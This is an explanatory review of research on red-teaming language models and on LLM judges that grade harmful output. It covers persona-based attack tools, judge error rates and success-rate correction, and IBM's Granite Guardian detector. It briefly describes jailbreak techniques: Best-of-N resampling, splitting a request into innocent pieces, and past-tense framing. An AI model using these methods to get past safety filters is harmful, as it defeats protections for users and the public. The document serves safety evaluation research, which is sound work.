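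The study does not establish that people red-team better with AI help than without it. Every participant worked by hand first and with personas last, so they had practised before using the personas, and they had three times as long to use them. The researchers acknowledge the problem with the order and call for a controlled comparison. They also recruited participants through their own contacts, and people who agree to try a colleague's tool may judge it more favourably than others would.

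Invented personas may also ease the strain of playing a malicious user, though the researchers did not measure distress. Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, and participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content in the first person. One said that "writing 'I' felt too close". An invented character gave participants some distance, but it may also make the attacks sound less like real people. One participant thought that most of the generated attacks read like an outsider's description of a group.

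In both the EvalAssist and PersonaTeaming studies, AI help made it easier to produce more material, but there is little sign that quantity alone improved the result. Neither study tried a cognitive forcing function. For example, red-teamers could write a few attacks of their own before the tool shows any, so that its ideas add to theirs instead of replacing them. Participants in the PersonaTeaming study happened to work in that order, but no group saw the suggestions first, so the study cannot show whether the order helped.

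## Judging whether an output is harmful

An LLM judge's mistakes can distort the attack success rate. In the earlier example, the true rate was 10% but the measured rate was 13.5%. In a hypothetical exercise of 200 attempts, the same judge would correctly flag 18 of the 20 harmful replies and wrongly flag nine of the 180 harmless ones, so the team would report 27 successes instead of 20.

A team that knows its judge's error rates can work backwards. Rearranging the earlier formula, with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, gives

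true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10.

This only works if the error rates come from outputs like those in the exercise. A judge's mistakes can also vary from one model to another, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model gives 24 harmful replies in 200 attempts. The judge catches 22 of them and wrongly flags only two harmless replies, because this model phrases its refusals more plainly. The team then reports 24 successes, or 12%, and the second model looks safer than the first although it produced more harmful output.

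Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. They treat the rate as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed if someone applied the intended definition of harm perfectly, which nobody observes directly. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and do so accurately. Allowing one attack many tries and another only one is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A definition of harm can also be precise without being valid. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling a reply harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that any program could apply without error but that has nothing to do with safety.

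### How judges fail on red-teaming output

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares LLM judges with people. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They screened the replies with one judge, StrongREJECT. People then graded 6,642 of the flagged replies on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

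They rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was 57% or 53% (the paper reports both), little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

These results probably understate how well judges would do across a whole red-teaming exercise. StrongREJECT had wrongly rated every harmless reply in the sample as harmful, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that are easy to grade. The study also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody graded the replies it rated safe.

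False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, 10,000 harmless replies would produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

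Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct. In the invented exercise, this lowers the rate from 13.5% to 9%. The result is closer to the true rate but slightly too low, because the correction removes the nine false alarms without adding the two missed replies.

Using several judges at once did not solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to a request before concluding that an attack has worked. It also offers a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges graded most accurately, on which their average accuracy rose to 70%. This benchmark suits researchers comparing attacks, but it is less suitable for a company looking for weaknesses, since the harms that are hardest to judge may be the ones the company most needs to find.

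### From EvaluLLM to EvalAssist

Ashktorab's research on LLM judges is mainly about the criteria they use and the people who write them. In 2024, she, Pan and colleagues interviewed experts about EvaluLLM. The experts needed help writing criteria that would make the judge's verdicts match their preferences. They also wanted to try a judge on a small part of their data first, and to be shown any signs of bias in its verdicts.

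Both wishes influenced EvalAssist, the tool to which the team later added a generator of test cases. Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, report more than 700 users inside IBM. The tool works as follows:

1. The user chooses between direct assessment, in which the judge grades each output on its own, and pairwise comparison, in which it compares outputs two at a time.
2. The user writes a criterion. For direct assessment, they also list the possible verdicts, such as "harmful", "partly harmful" and "harmless". They can add background, such as the prompt that produced the output.
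3. The user picks a judge model, enters some outputs and, if they like, the verdict they expect for each.
4. The judge writes an assessment, chooses a verdict in light of it, and condenses the assessment into an explanation for the user.
5. The tool runs the judgment again with the options in a different order, and shows a warning in red if the verdict changes.
6. The user revises the criterion until they are satisfied, then downloads code that applies it to the full dataset.

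The fifth step checks for positional bias, a model's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in a list. This check catches verdicts that change with the order of the options, but it doesn't detect when a judge is consistently wrong.

In pairwise comparison, the judge compares every output with every other, so the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten outputs need 45 comparisons, and the 200 replies in the invented exercise would need 19,900. The method also cannot produce an attack success rate on its own, because the reply judged more harmful may still be harmless. Red-teamers would need direct assessment for that, though they could use pairwise comparison to rank confirmed failures by severity.

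### How people wrote and revised their criteria

In another paper titled *EvalAssist* (2024), Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment with 15 IBM employees who had evaluated models before, mostly engineers and researchers. Each participant did three tasks, once with each method:

- judging which summary of a news article was best
- judging how inclusive an email about an office Christmas party was
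- judging whether an HR chatbot's answer was faithful to a policy document.

None of the tasks concerned harmful output. The email task comes closest to judging harm, because "inclusive", like "harmful", means different things to different people. Some participants wanted the email to mention every major winter holiday, while others wanted it to mention none. One took inclusiveness to be about money and checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 limit.

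Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said it depended on the task. Those who liked direct assessment felt more in control, and one pointed out that a ranking still has a winner when every output is bad. Those who preferred pairwise comparison found it easier for judging vague qualities, such as what makes a summary good.

Participants ran more evaluations per task with direct assessment and found its explanations more helpful, although the explanations for pairwise comparison took an extra click to open. Trust in the judge did not differ significantly between the methods. The paper concludes that people and the judge agreed more under direct assessment, but its results do not support this, showing only a marginal difference in agreement between tasks (p = 0.08).

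Positional bias appeared in 35% of the 131 evaluations. People found the indicator more helpful when it had detected a problem, and one participant responded by simplifying and rephrasing the criteria.

With direct assessment, participants most often made the criterion more specific (37% of changes) or switched to a different judge model (18%). They also added or removed possible verdicts, or listed things the judge should not accept. Some criteria became so specific that they suited one article and would have failed on others, but one participant wrote only "The email is inclusive", which left the judge to decide what that meant.

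Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples while they write a criterion, so that they don't fit it to a single case. They also want tools to let users switch between the two methods, make explanations easier to find, and warn about other biases, such as a judge's preference for long answers or for its own writing. They recommend that the people affected by an evaluation agree on what its main terms mean before relying on a judge. The experiment did not test these recommendations, but a red team could easily adopt most of them. MetricMate, another tool Ashktorab worked on, addresses part of the problem by letting users break a criterion into smaller ones and attach examples of success and failure.

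Switching judges is riskier in red-teaming than it was in this experiment. A company that tries several judges and keeps the one whose judgments it agrees with may end up with the one that reports the fewest failures. Choosing the judge before the exercise starts, based on a separate set of graded replies, would be safer.

### Granite Guardian

EvalAssist users can also choose a judge that IBM trained specifically to detect harm. In *Granite Guardian* (2024), Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues describe version 3.0, the first in this model family. Ashktorab is one of the paper's 23 authors, but not one of the five who share the main credit. IBM has since released newer versions, so the results below apply only to 3.0.

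Granite Guardian answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text contains a given risk, and gives a probability. It can check both prompts and responses for harm in general, or specifically for social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour or violence. It can also check prompts for jailbreaking. For systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, it has separate checks for whether the document is relevant, whether the answer is faithful to it, and whether the answer addresses the question. Users can also define their own risks, though Padhi and colleagues warn that users need to test these definitions.

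People labelled part of the data used to train Granite Guardian. The team took 7,000 opening messages from a public dataset on harmlessness, had three language models reply to them, and paid annotators to label each pair of message and reply. Three people labelled each pair independently. The team then trained early versions of Granite Guardian and sent the annotators 1,000 more examples on which those versions were least certain.

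The rest was synthetic. Language models wrote harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis, to train Granite Guardian not to flag them. They also wrote plainly harmful requests and disguised them using 24 strategies, one or three at a time. One strategy splits a request into innocent-looking pieces for the target model to reassemble, and another sets the request in the past. The team collected more jailbreak prompts by running automated red-teaming methods against IBM's Granite models and Mistral's open model Mixtral.

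Of the Ashktorab papers described here, this one uses LLM red-teaming most directly. But it uses the attacks to train a detector and does not study how people devise them.

On a combined set of public benchmarks, the larger Granite Guardian model caught 73.5% of the harmful texts, and 78.1% of its flags were correct. It scored 0.871 on AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful text as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best competing model, from Meta's Llama Guard series, scored 0.841. The smaller Granite Guardian model scored 0.782, and nearly four in ten of its flags were wrong.

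Even when a model has a good AUC, users still have to choose a threshold, the probability above which the model flags a text. Padhi and colleagues report what share of harmful texts the larger model caught at three false-alarm rates. The last three columns of the table below apply those rates to the invented exercise, which has 20 harmful and 180 harmless replies.

| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Harmful texts caught | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Reported success rate |
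|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.6% | about 14 | 18 | 16% |
| 1% | 29.0% | about 6 | about 2 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | about 1 | about 0 | under 1% |

The same 200 replies could therefore give a success rate of either 16% or under 1%, depending on a setting that few readers would think to ask about. The benchmark rates may not hold for replies to real attacks. Padhi and colleagues also caution that the models may behave unexpectedly under attack and were trained and tested only in English.

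### Disagreement and deference

There are strong reasons to have people write the criterion. Without one, nobody can say whether a judge has made a mistake, and the organisation running the test is a better source than a general-purpose model on which harms matter to its users. But the judge may not follow a written criterion. One participant in the EvalAssist experiment complained that the model "didn't enforce my criteria", and that repeated revisions had not fixed its shortcomings.

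People also disagree about harm when they work from the same written guidelines. Granite Guardian's annotators agreed well on violence and unethical behaviour, with scores between 0.86 and 0.89. They agreed less on jailbreaking, the category closest to red-teaming, than on most other categories, with scores of 0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for responses. The paper does not name the measure of agreement. The 18 annotators it lists all lived in the United States, eight of them in Florida, and a more international group might have disagreed more.

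Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. Padhi and colleagues give "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt. It may come from a thief or from someone locked out of their own phone, and the text alone doesn't show which.

People can also disagree about what the test is for. The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. That criterion suits a study of whether models refuse, but a team estimating the danger to the public might reasonably count the same reply as harmless.

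Deference to the judge is harder to notice. Some participants in the EvalAssist experiment changed the verdicts they had expected to give after reading the judge's explanations. One said the judge was "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". That may be true, since an explanation can draw attention to something a hurried reader missed. But wrong explanations can also persuade people, much as some employees in the HR study built their replies on hallucinated suggestions. The experiment did not check the changed verdicts against an independent standard, so it is unclear whether people were more often corrected or misled. When people move towards the judge's verdicts, agreement rises even if the judge is no better.

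*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* objects to the common practice of having people review a judge's scores. People who see a score first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, so their review is not an independent check.

Red-teamers can avoid this by grading a sample of replies, including some that the judge passed as safe, before they see any verdicts. In the invented exercise, a careful review of only the 27 flagged replies would find the nine false alarms but miss the two harmful replies among the 173 that the judge passed.
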